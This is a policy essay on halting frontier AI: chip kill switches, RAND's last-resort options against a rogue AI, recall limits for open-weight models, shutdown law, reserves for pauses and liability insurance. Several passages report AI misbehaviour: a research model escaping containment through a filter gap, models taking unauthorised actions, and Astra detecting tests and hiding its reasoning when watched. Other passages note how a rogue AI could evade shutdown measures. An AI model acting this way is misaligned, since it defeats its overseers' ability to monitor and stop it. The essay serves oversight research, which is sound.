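Indian executives described the loss in stronger terms in NDTV's *90 Minutes To Shutdown*. Ashish Tandon, who runs the security company Indusface, said of Indian businesses that "a single foreign government's decision had become their outage". But Fable 5 had been public for only three days, so few companies can have rebuilt essential operations around it. Withdrawing a model that customers had used for a year would probably do far more damage. The loss of Mythos 5 may have mattered more, because its users included organisations that defend critical infrastructure. The government let some of them use it again on 26 June.

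The withdrawal probably did not make anyone much safer. When Anthropic repeated Amazon's work, several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, and every model Anthropic tested could do that too. One of those models was Kimi K2.7, a Chinese open-weight model that no American order could recall. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but it named the models, so others could check the result.

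The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored both models the next day. By then the company had trained a new classifier, an automated filter for requests, which blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked more harmless coding requests than before. According to Lutnick's statement, quoted in AEI's *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance*, the company also agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity.

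The episode was an encouraging but fairly easy test of shutdown capacity. Anthropic removed a model from worldwide use in one evening, even though customers could also reach it through three outside cloud platforms. But the model did not resist, and the company knew where it was running. Restoring it took almost nineteen days, partly because the two sides had not agreed in advance on what would count as a fix. Officials reportedly wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many security experts consider impossible for any current model.

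Anthropic has since begun drafting a common severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a method of bypassing safeguards on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack and how easy it is to find. Going by Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on the first criterion. A scale like this could give companies and officials a reason to keep a model running instead of withdrawing it every time someone finds a new bypass.

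The episode may also discourage people from reporting flaws. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors, and it is unclear whether Jassy expected his remarks to lead to a recall. An Amazon engineer told Herrera and Nolan that employees joked about their company having "snitched".

### Chips and a standing ability to halt

Training the most capable models takes many thousands of specialised chips, so a control built into the chips could stop systems whose owners refuse to cooperate. *AI Takeover Failsafes*, an annotated list of sixteen emergency measures by one person, friedrichhi, includes two designs. A kill switch disables a chip when the chip receives a signal, while a dead man's switch disables it unless people keep authorising it to run.

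A kill switch does not work if its signal cannot reach the chip, for example because the owner has disconnected it from outside networks. A dead man's switch would still work, because the chip stops when its authorisation expires, but a fault in the authorisation system could stop every hospital or payment service that relies on the chips. If each authorisation lasted a week, a rogue system could run for up to seven days after people had decided to stop it. Shorter authorisations would reduce that delay but leave less time to repair a fault before harmless services went down.

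In friedrichhi's opinion, chip kill switches would work for longer than any other measure that leaves civilisation intact, because an AI system could escape them only by making its own chips, which is probably decades away. But an AI system could also escape by finding chips without the switch. Chips already in use would lack it unless someone could add it later, and some countries might never require it. Governments would also have to know where the chips were, by tracking shipments and inventories or by having the chips report their location. Lawfare notes that policymakers may have no remedy for mistakes once chips have left the country.

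The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's governance team wants chip controls to be part of an "Off Switch", Barnett and Scher's term for the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI development throughout the world. A "Halt" would be an actual global moratorium, lasting until researchers had good reason to think they could continue safely, which might take decades. Barnett and Scher favour an eventual Halt, but they argue that even people who don't should want the Off Switch, since humanity ought to be able to stop if it decides to. The monitoring involved could also help keep dangerous AI away from terrorists.

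This is a good argument for building the capacity early, because negotiating inspections during an emergency would take too long. It is less persuasive to anyone who fears that governments would use the switch once they had it. Barnett and Scher concede that an Off Switch would be difficult to build, and that a Halt would delay the benefits of AI and is not a complete strategy. They rate its risk of locking the world into bad values or institutions as medium, and its risks of loss of control, misuse and war as low.

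Much of the design is still missing. Barnett and Scher list roughly 400 research questions, including how governments could monitor computing power and which chips they would need to watch after a Halt began. If developers learned to train dangerous models with far fewer chips, inspectors would have many more places to check.

They also consider a world in which countries slow one another's AI projects by threatening sabotage. This would require less cooperation than an Off Switch, but they rate its risk of war as high. The threats work only while rivals can see and reach each other's projects.

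### Last resorts against a global rogue AI

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a RAND paper, Vermeer (2025) examined what the United States could do if prevention and local containment had both failed. In his scenario, an AI system has spread around the world, or soon will, and poses an imminent and catastrophic threat. He examined nuclear explosions in space, an internet shutdown and AI tools that would attack the rogue system. He considered only technical measures that could have global reach and that the United States might carry out alone at short notice, so he excluded cutting power to particular data centres. He also left out physical strikes and microwave weapons, which he thought would be hard to use on a global scale.

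A nuclear explosion at high altitude produces an electromagnetic pulse, which can induce damaging voltages in electronics on the ground. Vermeer estimated that one explosion would produce a strong enough pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Covering just a tenth of the Earth's roughly 150 million square kilometres of land would take about 150 explosions, with pauses between them for the atmosphere to recover. The equipment might still survive, because a windowless building with metal siding reduces the field to about a tenth of its strength, and large data centres may have similar protection.

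The pulse would also cripple power grids and communications that people might need to fight the AI system. Other nuclear powers could mistake the explosions for the start of a war and retaliate. Vermeer thought it extremely unlikely that all the conditions for success would hold, especially in a global attack.

An internet shutdown could target the domain name system, which translates website names into the numerical addresses that computers use. Twelve organisations operate its root servers, and nine of them have their headquarters in the United States. If all the root servers went down, stored copies of their records would keep many lookups working at first, but most lookups would probably fail after a day. An AI system could get around such a shutdown by using numerical addresses directly.

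Another target is the routing system, which networks use to share the paths data can take. If all the main backbone companies withdrew their routes at once, nearly the whole internet would become unreachable. But many of these companies are outside the United States, and a capable AI system might set up other routes through smaller networks.

Governments could also disconnect equipment physically. There are more than 1,000 internet exchanges, the sites where networks connect, and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Vermeer estimated that disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and the most important groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic. Private connections and satellites would carry some of the rest. All these methods would only contain the AI system, so people would still have to finish removing it, without the internet to coordinate their work.

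The AI tools are the most speculative of the options. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves from computer to computer and use up the processing power that the rogue system needs. A kill switch in the digital vermin could be a weakness, because the rogue system might find and use it. "Hunter/killer AI" would find and delete the rogue system's copies. It could draw on whole data centres, while the rogue system would have to steal its computing power, but people might have to give it so much independence that they lose control of it too. Vermeer still considered AI tools more likely to work than the other two options.

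Vermeer concluded that existing measures were unlikely to be reliable, that governments should plan and coordinate before a crisis, and that prevention was therefore even more important. He is pessimistic partly because he assumes the United States would act alone and without preparation. He acknowledges that advance planning would allow other options, including rapid local and national shutdowns coordinated among several countries. He also says that engineers would have to restructure the internet before anyone could disconnect it quickly. His paper is good evidence against relying on an improvised global shutdown, but weaker evidence about how well a prepared one would work.

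### Copies that nobody can recall

No one can centrally shut down all copies of an open-weight model. Anyone who has downloaded its parameters can run it offline, and removing the original files does not affect existing copies. The same is true of a stolen model, and the developer may not know who has it.

Open-weight models generally trail the best closed ones, so withdrawing a closed model can keep an ability out of circulation only until open-weight models catch up. In the June case, if Anthropic's tests are right, there was no delay, because Kimi K2.7 could already reproduce what Amazon had reported.

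Suppose instead that the delay were six months. If a government withdrew a closed model in June because of a new hacking skill, people could download a model with a similar skill in December. The withdrawal would still help if software companies used those six months to fix the weaknesses the model could find.

Some control remains after a model's weights are released, because the largest open-weight models need powerful hardware to run at scale. A cloud company can refuse to host a dangerous model or cut off a customer who misuses it. These measures would probably hinder an operation involving thousands of agents more than they would hinder one person with a good computer. Capable models already run on consumer hardware, as friedrichhi points out. Responders cannot reach a model running there, so they have to protect the likely targets instead.

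### The cost of switching off

Dependence on AI can make even a working off switch hard to use, as Maharaj warned. Gruetzemacher goes further and regards severe dependence as a possible form of loss of control, even if no AI system resists, because a society may become unable to agree on a shutdown or may have lost the skills to manage without AI.

After the June withdrawal, Chandrakant Agrawal, the head of the Indian technology company AppSquadz, told NDTV that businesses should record which of their operations depend on AI, maintain relationships with several suppliers and design their software so that they can switch models. Notion's move to Opus 4.8 shows how much being able to switch can help. But Opus 4.8 also came from Anthropic, and a flaw shared by all of a company's models, or an intrusion into its systems, could disable the substitute too. For essential services, the fallback should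 therefore come from another supplier or involve no AI at all.

Gruetzemacher argues that such preparations also make officials more likely to authorise a drastic shutdown, because they know that the harm will be manageable. A hospital that can work for a week without its AI services therefore helps other people as well as its own patients, because it gives officials one less reason to delay a shutdown.

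### Shutdown duties in law

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have regulated developers of the largest AI models. Before training a model, they would have needed to be able to carry out a prompt "full shutdown". They would also have had to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. The shutdown duty covered only copies under the developer's control, so it would not have applied to copies of open-weight models run by others. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, objecting that it singled out the largest and most expensive models although smaller ones might prove just as dangerous.

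The laws that California and New York have since adopted require safety frameworks and incident reports but do not require developers to be able to shut a model down. The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have a stop button or similar procedure that brings them to a safe halt, although this duty does not yet apply. For general-purpose models, the Act allows the European Commission to request a withdrawal or recall and to fine a company that refuses.

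The US government had no comparable law in June 2026, so it used export controls, which let the Commerce Department tell a company by private letter that particular exports need a licence. The department had often sent such letters about shipments of chip technology to China, but an order covering every foreign national in the world was unprecedented, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*.

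The order's legal basis is uncertain. The department treated using a model over the internet as an export, yet it had said in published opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software was not an export, as Mayer Brown explained in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that it may not already have had that power. A Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export control bureau, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and were not required to.

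Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but it wants a transparent process, set out in law and based on technical evidence. Such a process would also help in an emergency, since a company that doubts an order's legality may lose hours consulting lawyers. Limiting access to a model before its release is easier than withdrawing it afterwards. DW reported that OpenAI initially gave GPT-5.6 only to vetted partners at the government's request, so the public had no access to lose.

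Members of Congress have proposed more direct rules. *AI models are escaping their cages*, from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, calls for a kill switch and describes an AI Incident Reporting Act. The act would require developers of the most advanced models to tell the Commerce Department about dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents within seven days. In the most serious cases, the department would have 48 hours to notify Congress. Reports on a seven-day deadline would be too slow to trigger an emergency shutdown, but they could help officials learn which models might need one.

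## Money, time and computing power held back for a pause

Anthropic took Fable 5 offline in one evening and needed almost nineteen days to bring it back. A worse fault could keep a company's best model off the market, or halt its training, for many months, while the company kept paying most of its costs. The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, notes from Anthropic's stock-market filing that the company buys most of its computing power under multi-year commitments. It therefore could not easily give up that computing power while it looked for a fix.

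Each week that a company holds back, its competitors can release a better model and win over customers, investors and researchers, as the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez (2026) points out in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*. In July 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies described the same pressure in a letter that Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. They wrote that the world lacked the tools to deliberately slow AI development across the whole frontier, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them.

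The financial damage from a pause depends on what the company stops. If it only stops training stronger models, customers can keep using the current ones, and revenue may not fall until a rival offers something better. If it withdraws a model, revenue falls the same day. In both cases safety researchers need computing power immediately, because each week of waiting makes the pause longer and more expensive.

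### Money

If a pause cut revenue by a quarter at a company that earns and spends $2 billion a month, the company would run short by $500 million a month, or $3 billion over half a year. Without that money in reserve, it would have to restart early or persuade investors to cover the shortfall just when its main product looks dangerous.

In the first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from September 2023, Anthropic committed to pause scaling its models, or delay their release, whenever its ability to scale exceeded its ability to follow its own safety procedures. It also committed to manage its plans and finances so that it could afford such a pause. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's interest in such policies, Anthropic called the commitment to pause perhaps the most notable part of the policy.

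The two promises belonged together, since a company is unlikely to pause if pausing would bankrupt it. But a promise to manage finances prudently is much weaker than a fund. A fund has a known size, and a company can put it under the control of someone other than the managers who want to buy more chips.

In spring 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* still described the 2023 original as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. By 2026 the company had changed its position. It now distinguishes between plans it expects to carry out whatever other companies do and more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" alone. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused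 would lose its ability to do safety research.

That is a serious argument, but it leaves the financial undertaking with little purpose, since a company that had saved enough for a pause could now decide to keep training because its rivals were doing so. Anthropic is still free to pause. It raised $81.3 billion when it went public in November 2026, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). That would pay for a long pause, but it is shareholders' money, and only what the company sets aside for safety would be a safety reserve.

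In its October filing, quoted in Tech Trenches' sceptical blog post *Same Song, New Ticker*, Anthropic disclosed that it had delayed training a new model for more than a month and warned future shareholders that safety measures could slow its progress and reduce its revenue. Investors who bought shares after reading this have less reason to complain about the next delay. When Anthropic announced the delay more prominently on 30 November, its shares rose by about 7%. Index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay, but they showed no sign of panic over the six-week delay.

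### Time, or "burning a lead"

A company with a six-month lead over its rivals can pause for five months to do safety work and still release its next model a month before anyone else has one as good. People in AI safety call this "burning" a lead. *Plan 1 and Plan 2*, a post arguing for an international halt, applies the term to the whole United States and treats the country burning its full lead on safety as an optimistic case.

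However, leads are short. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, considers a six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies rarely lead each other by more than a few months, or Chinese models by more than six to twelve months, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a page hostile to his proposals. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead and about an eighth of a one-year lead.

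Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026. Amodei later wrote, as quoted by Tech Trenches, that the company had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result.

A lead over rivals is also an awkward reserve because nobody can check how large it is. A company knows which models its rivals have released but not what they are testing, so a company that believes it is six months ahead may be only two months ahead. Gan's companion paper, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), cites work by Fudenberg and Koh in which hidden capabilities make it harder for two competing firms to keep to a slower pace.

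In October 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander defended a strategy that depends on such a lead. His essay, *Against SURA*, sorts plans for surviving powerful AI into two classes. Plan A is to work for a global pause, and Plan C covers everything else. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, describes the main version of Plan C in *Contra Scott on SURA* (Vitalik, 2026). In this version, companies that take alignment seriously first race ahead of those that do not. Just before AI becomes dangerously superhuman, they agree among themselves to pause. They then put all their effort into making one AI system safe, and release it at the last moment before the others catch up.

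"SURA" is Alexander's abbreviation for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness". Its supporters think that a company building something potentially catastrophic should stop even if its rivals continue, and that its employees should quit and warn the public. Alexander prefers Plan A to everything else but doubts that it will happen. He therefore wants careful people to stay at the front, so that someone has a lead to use up if Plan A fails to happen. He argues that if the careful companies stop alone, they give up Plan C for a somewhat better chance of Plan A.

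The argument depends heavily on how much researchers could achieve in the time a lead gives them. In an exchange that appears in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Alexander put the chance of success at 90% or more for a really good version of Plan C. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, found it "extremely wild" to expect anyone to solve alignment with a lead of six to twelve months. Alexander said he had started from his overall estimate of a 25% chance of doom and cut it by a little more than half, because a world with a well-run Plan C would be much better than the one he expects. His figure therefore adjusts another guess and is not based on an account of what researchers would do in those months.

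Buterin objects for a different reason. He thinks Plan C amounts in practice to the cruder view that America must win, since in both cases people who consider themselves the good side speed up to get ahead of the bad side. He would rather they followed rules that would still work if everyone adopted them. Plan C does badly on that test because if two careful companies both race to build a lead, each reduces the other's, and they may reach the dangerous stage sooner with no lead left to use for a pause.

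In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Geoffrey Irving (2026) replies that Alexander attacked only the weakest form of unilateral pause. In Irving's version, a leading company stops its largest training runs and perhaps smaller experiments meant to improve capabilities. It defines the pause to suit its own teams, moves the affected staff to alignment and product work, and resumes training if its pause does not lead others to follow. The company risks only the lead it loses while waiting to see whether they do.

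This seems the most practical use of a lead that anyone in the dispute has described, though Irving sees a difficulty with it. Nobody will announce whether the pause has worked, so managers would have to interpret ambiguous behaviour by their rivals, and companies do not often act on such evidence. Setting a date in advance to review the decision would help. Mowshowitz, who is much more sympathetic than Alexander to calls to stop, accepts that carrying out SURA in full would damage Plan C. But he thinks the effect of a few more people quitting or speaking out is unclear and could be good for both plans.

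### Slowing everyone at once

If all the leading companies slow down together, none of them has to give up its position. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed this in September. Amodei had become convinced because AI was starting to speed up the development of its own successors, and because the agents in the Hugging Face attack had shown what a more capable group might do. By "pacing" he meant giving companies enough time to align and safeguard each model while training continued, and having outsiders confirm that they had done so.

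His plan had three steps. First, each company would give independent evaluators access similar to what its own employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would help where competition law prevented this. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

When thousands of people called for a six-month pause in 2023, Amodei thought researchers would have had little to study, because that year's models could hardly deceive anyone or act by themselves. Current models can do both, and he believes an extra year or two of alignment research on them could greatly reduce the danger.

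Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI backed the plan and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk also endorsed it, but said that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding capabilities from the public would not address failures inside a laboratory, where the Hugging Face attack began. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, however, that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI.

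On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, turned the plan into five principles for American legislation. He still calls a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he thinks companies can build it safely. The principle closest to a time reserve would require a company that had trained a much more capable model to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to work on the next generation's capabilities. Researchers would study the new model during the wait, which the authorities could extend, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

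A wait of this kind would not change American companies' positions relative to each other, but it could shrink their lead over China. If it delayed every generation of models by the full 60 to 90 days and Chinese developers had no delay, a six-month lead would be gone after two or three generations. The actual loss would be smaller, because people and older models could continue the research during the wait.

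Anthropic is testing a 14-day version on itself, with safety and security work exempt. It has also delayed the start of pretraining, the long and expensive first stage of training, for its next model from November to January at the earliest. According to UA.News, Amodei said no safety incident had caused the delay. Dozens of engineers have moved from capabilities to safety, security and monitoring, and more than 100 others are following. Smaller research projects continue, which will make up for some of the lost time.

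A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become. Such limits would need an agreed measure of progress. OpenAI has offered the perplexity of its base models, which Mowshowitz describes in his newsletter *AI #197*. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, in this case before any further training. Companies already calculate it, which makes it convenient, but a model that predicts text slightly better may be much better at hacking, or no better at all.

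The clearest result of the two essays so far is that outside evaluators now work inside both companies. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz welcomes this but thinks the evaluators have less than the "employee-like" access the companies promised, partly because the companies want to protect their trade secrets.

Without access, outsiders cannot tell whether a delay is real. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when training starts, and that the company alone decides when its safety work is good enough. New Claude models also went on sale in September and November as usual. The blog suggests that the warnings are marketing for a newly listed company. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) answers this charge well by noting that Amodei was already worrying in public about an AI "arms race" in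 2017, when he was an ordinary OpenAI employee. But outsiders cannot verify a delay even if the warnings are sincere, and an evaluator who could confirm the dates would settle more than an argument about motives.

### Computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI promised its new Superalignment team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. Because the amount was based on the 2023 stock, it would become a smaller share of the total as OpenAI added computing power. If the total doubled every year, the promised fifth would equal about an eightieth of the total in 2027.

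The team lasted less than a year. Jan Leike, who had led it with Ilya Sutskever, wrote when he resigned in May 2024 that it had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported that month, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI had never delivered the promised share and had repeatedly turned down the team's requests. A yearly schedule and an outside auditor would have exposed the shortfall much earlier.

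Safety research still gets a small share of AI research resources. During one week of 2026, it used about 6% of Anthropic's research computing power, according to company figures that Gan cites. In 2024, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use.

Gan models which uses of computing power should be cut to give safety research more. In the model, a single company divides its computing power among capability research (which makes models stronger), safety research and paying customers. At "full speed", capability research gets 50%, safety research 5% and customers 45%. The model covers a dangerous period of 18 months, from AI that can automate programming to AI that outperforms the best human experts.

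A regulator who wants more safety research can take the computing power for it from customers or from capability research. If it comes from customers, new models arrive on the same dates as before, but people get less use out of models in the meantime. If it comes from capability research, new models are delayed, which gives safety researchers longer to prepare for each one but also leaves the world exposed for longer to the models it already has. Halving the share for capability research slows that research by only about 30% at first, because the last chips added contribute least. The company's growing stock of chips makes up part of the difference, so the 18 months become about 22.

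Gan adds up the danger over the whole period into a single number, H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). Each fixed amount of new safety knowledge cuts all the danger still to come by the same percentage, so knowledge gained in the first month protects people for the remaining seventeen. Customers also lose least in the early months, when the models are weaker. The best policy is therefore "front-loaded", with safety taking its largest share relative to customers at the beginning.

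In the main example, the regulator may reduce the services customers receive over the period by at most 11.5%, or about two months' worth. Within that limit, shifting resources from customer services to early safety work lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the starting probability is lower. H drops by nearly half in both cases, from 1.39 to 0.71 and from 0.29 to 0.15. This near-halving is the model's finding, while the starting probabilities of 75% and 25% are Gan's assumptions. Letting the regulator cut capability research as well improves the result by less than one percentage point.

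The figures rest on these assumptions:

| Assumption | Value | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of catastrophe at full speed | 75%, or 25% in a milder case | 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group |
| Probability if development first pauses for a year | 40%, or 10% in the milder case | The group's estimate for a stricter safety regime, which Gan treats as a pause |
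| Length of the dangerous period at full speed | 18 months | The same worked example |
| Longest delay allowed for any model | 12 months | The group's estimate of how far behind a rival is |
| Growth of computing power | Doubles every six months | Gan's illustration, close to Anthropic's recent growth in spending |
| Services customers may lose | 11.5% | Gan's choice |

The results depend mostly on the second row, which Gan uses to calculate how productive safety research is. At the resulting rate, one year of safety research at its ordinary 5% share removes almost two-thirds of all later danger. If a year of research achieves much less than that, the extra chips will also achieve much less. Gan also assumes that safety knowledge stays valid as models become more capable, that the danger ends when the 18 months do, and that the regulator can see how the company uses its chips and enforce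 the shares. He presents the results as consequences of these judgements, not as estimates of the real risk.

The case for taking computing power early is stronger than the case for taking it from customers. In the main example, taking it from customers does less harm because they get nearly all the computing power that capability research no longer needs once the dangerous period is over, and any delay keeps them waiting for it. If chips built for training turned out to be useless for serving customers, a delay would harm customers little, and capability research should give up some computing power too. The answer also changes if capability research uses more than about 64% of the computing power to begin with. According to Anthropic's accounts, at least 73% of its spending on computing power goes to uses other than serving paying customers, and on those figures its own research should give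 up computing power first.

Gan's most useful result for a company deciding on a reserve today may be that it would gain little by waiting for better information. A fixed share chosen before anyone knows how well safety research works does almost as well as one chosen afterwards, unless the safety work also speeds up capabilities. That exception is worrying because regulators would struggle to tell the two kinds of research apart.

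### What OpenAI's pauses cost

OpenAI has made the best-documented pauses so far. After the Hugging Face attack, it stopped its most capable models from running code or using internet-connected tools in its research clusters. It also halted reinforcement learning, the training stage in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold longer, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). The company cited the attack and early evidence that its coming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for hacking ability in OpenAI's safety framework.

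The company described the costs and delays to its research as significant. Its most exact figure is for monitoring, which adds an estimated 20% to the computing power that the monitored models use. A company already running its chips at full capacity would have to take that computing power from other work, so a reserve of computing power needs to cover monitoring as well as research.

The pause also showed that idle chips can't always be used right away. Many Astra projects had to wait while engineers moved them to more secure systems, and OpenAI prioritized safety and alignment work. If it had kept a secure cluster ready, safety researchers could have started at once. Mynavi News reports that Anthropic now requires restricted clusters for training and running its most sensitive models. Part of such a cluster could serve as a reserve.

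OpenAI would not tell journalists when the slowdown had begun or when it would end. Mia Glaese, its head of safety, said in August that things were very far from back to normal. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment, and its kill switch failed* (2026), an internal research model found a gap in the company's network filters on 20 September and escaped from a restricted training environment, so the August work had evidently not closed every gap.

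OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models again, for the second time in three months according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. This time, instead of setting a restart date, it would resume training only once additional safeguards were in place, a spokesperson told Axios, as relayed in Report's *Axios* (2026). A condition is better than a date if the aim is to fix the problem, but it makes the cost of the pause impossible to predict, and a company without reserves would be under pressure to declare the condition met.

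Not all rivals followed OpenAI's August slowdown. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasted it with Meta's acceleration. Anthropic had suspended some hacking tests and high-risk training environments in August after its own models took unauthorised actions, and later resumed most of the training with tighter monitoring.

The time did not settle whether Astra was safe. Outside testers found that the model detected about half the time that it was being tested, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. Rodriguez says the testers told OpenAI that they could not determine whether the model was safe, and the company released it anyway.

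## Insurance, liability and funds to pay for a catastrophe

A safety reserve helps a company cover the cost of acting cautiously, but it doesn't compensate people harmed by a failure. They would have to seek compensation from the company, its insurers or the state. Arranging the money for this in advance could also make a failure less likely, because a developer that expects to pay for an accident has a reason to prevent it.

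### Harms larger than the company

A company cannot lose more than it is worth. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion is about to train a model with a 1% chance of causing $5 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $50 billion, but the company would be bankrupt after the first $1 trillion, so its own expected loss is at most $10 billion. If a $20 billion safeguard would remove the danger, society should want the company to buy it, but shareholders would be at least $10 billion better off on average without it.

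Lawyers call a company "judgment-proof" if it could not pay a court's judgment in full. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) points out that such a company has too little reason to take care, and that its victims go partly uncompensated. The paper cites estimates that Hurricane Katrina caused $125 billion in damage and that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion. The largest technology companies could perhaps pay for a disaster the size of Katrina, but none could pay for one the size of the pandemic.

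The $10 billion in the example is also a maximum. Victims might fail to prove that the developer was at fault, and much of a company's market value comes from expected future profits, which a catastrophe would destroy. When Anthropic filed to sell shares in October 2026, CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* put its expected value at more than $1 trillion. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* reports that the company had about $131 billion on hand and had committed to spend roughly $800 billion on computing power. If a company like this could raise only $200 billion for victims, its expected loss in the example would fall to $2 billion.

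Cristian Trout of the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which insures AI agents, considers other distortions more important (*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, 2025). He points to the race for market share, safety research that also benefits rivals who did not pay for it, and overconfident founders. These problems would make a company careless even about harms it could afford to compensate. A larger compensation fund would not correct founders' overconfidence, but an annual bill might help, because they would have to pay it whether or not they believed in the risk.

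### Ways to make developers pay

| Instrument | Who pays, and when | What triggers payment to victims | Intended effect on developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory insurance | Developers pay regular premiums | The developer becomes liable for harm that the policy covers | Insurers inspect them and charge careless ones more |
| Bond or reserve | The developer deposits money before training | The model causes harm; otherwise the developer gets the money back | They risk losing money they have already handed over |
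| Fee for each training run | The developer pays the government before training | A disaster exceeds what private insurance can cover | Lower risk means a lower fee |
| Shared liability | Other AI companies pay after a disaster | The damage exceeds what the responsible company can pay | Companies watch one another |
| Punitive damages for near misses | The responsible company pays after a smaller accident | A court finds that the accident could have become a catastrophe | Near misses become expensive |
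| Catastrophe bond | Investors deposit money in advance, in return for interest | A catastrophe meets a definition in the contract | Riskier developers pay more interest |
| State guarantee | Taxpayers pay after a disaster, perhaps with help from earlier fees | The damage exceeds a cap on private payments | The state demands precautions in return |

**Compulsory insurance** works best with clear rules on who is liable. Trout's *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) proposes making developers strictly liable for catastrophic accidents, so victims would not have to prove fault. Liability would be exclusive, meaning victims could sue only the developer, and the law would cap it to keep premiums affordable. Trout doubts that a cap far above $200 billion would make developers more careful, and expects it would mostly make them scale back their activity.

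Insurers cannot supply nearly that much. Trout estimates that no company has more than $20 billion of such cover in total. In the example, a $20 billion policy would pay for 0.4% of the damage and add only 2% to what the company could pay itself. The same policy would make much more difference to a start-up with few assets. For the largest developers, the main benefit would have to come from the insurer's inspections and conditions.

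Insurers do not always use that influence well. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff found that cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of cover and did little to demand better security. By reimbursing ransoms, they arguably also helped finance the criminals. The study appears in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank.

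Trout proposes a law, limited to catastrophic risks, that would encourage AI companies to form a single mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. The mutual would have no competitors, so it would not need to relax its standards to win business. But the companies it inspects would also own it, so it would need some independence from them. Trout would also ban pure captives, subsidiaries that insure only their parent company. A captive leaves the risk with the parent and gives no outsider a financial reason to check the parent's safety work.

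A bond posted before training would come out of the company's own assets, so it would not increase the company's maximum loss. But it would set aside some money for victims that the company could not spend on chips or use to pay other creditors.

A fee could do more for incentives. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes that developers pay the government a fee for each large training run in return for government cover against disasters too big for private insurers. In the example, a fee of $40 billion, or 1% of the $4 trillion the company could not pay, would close the gap. If the company then halved the risk, it would save $20 billion in fees and $5 billion in its own expected losses, for a total of $25 billion, which equals the benefit to society.

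The 1% risk is hard to estimate. Trout would survey experts, including the developers, and reward answers that proved more common than respondents had predicted. In theory, respondents would do best by answering honestly, as long as most others did too. Developers would still be tempted to understate the risk, so the government could ignore a company's own answers when setting its fee. But honest experts can still be wrong, and there would be no record of past catastrophes to check their estimates against. If they put the risk at 0.1% instead of 1%, the fee would be $4 billion.

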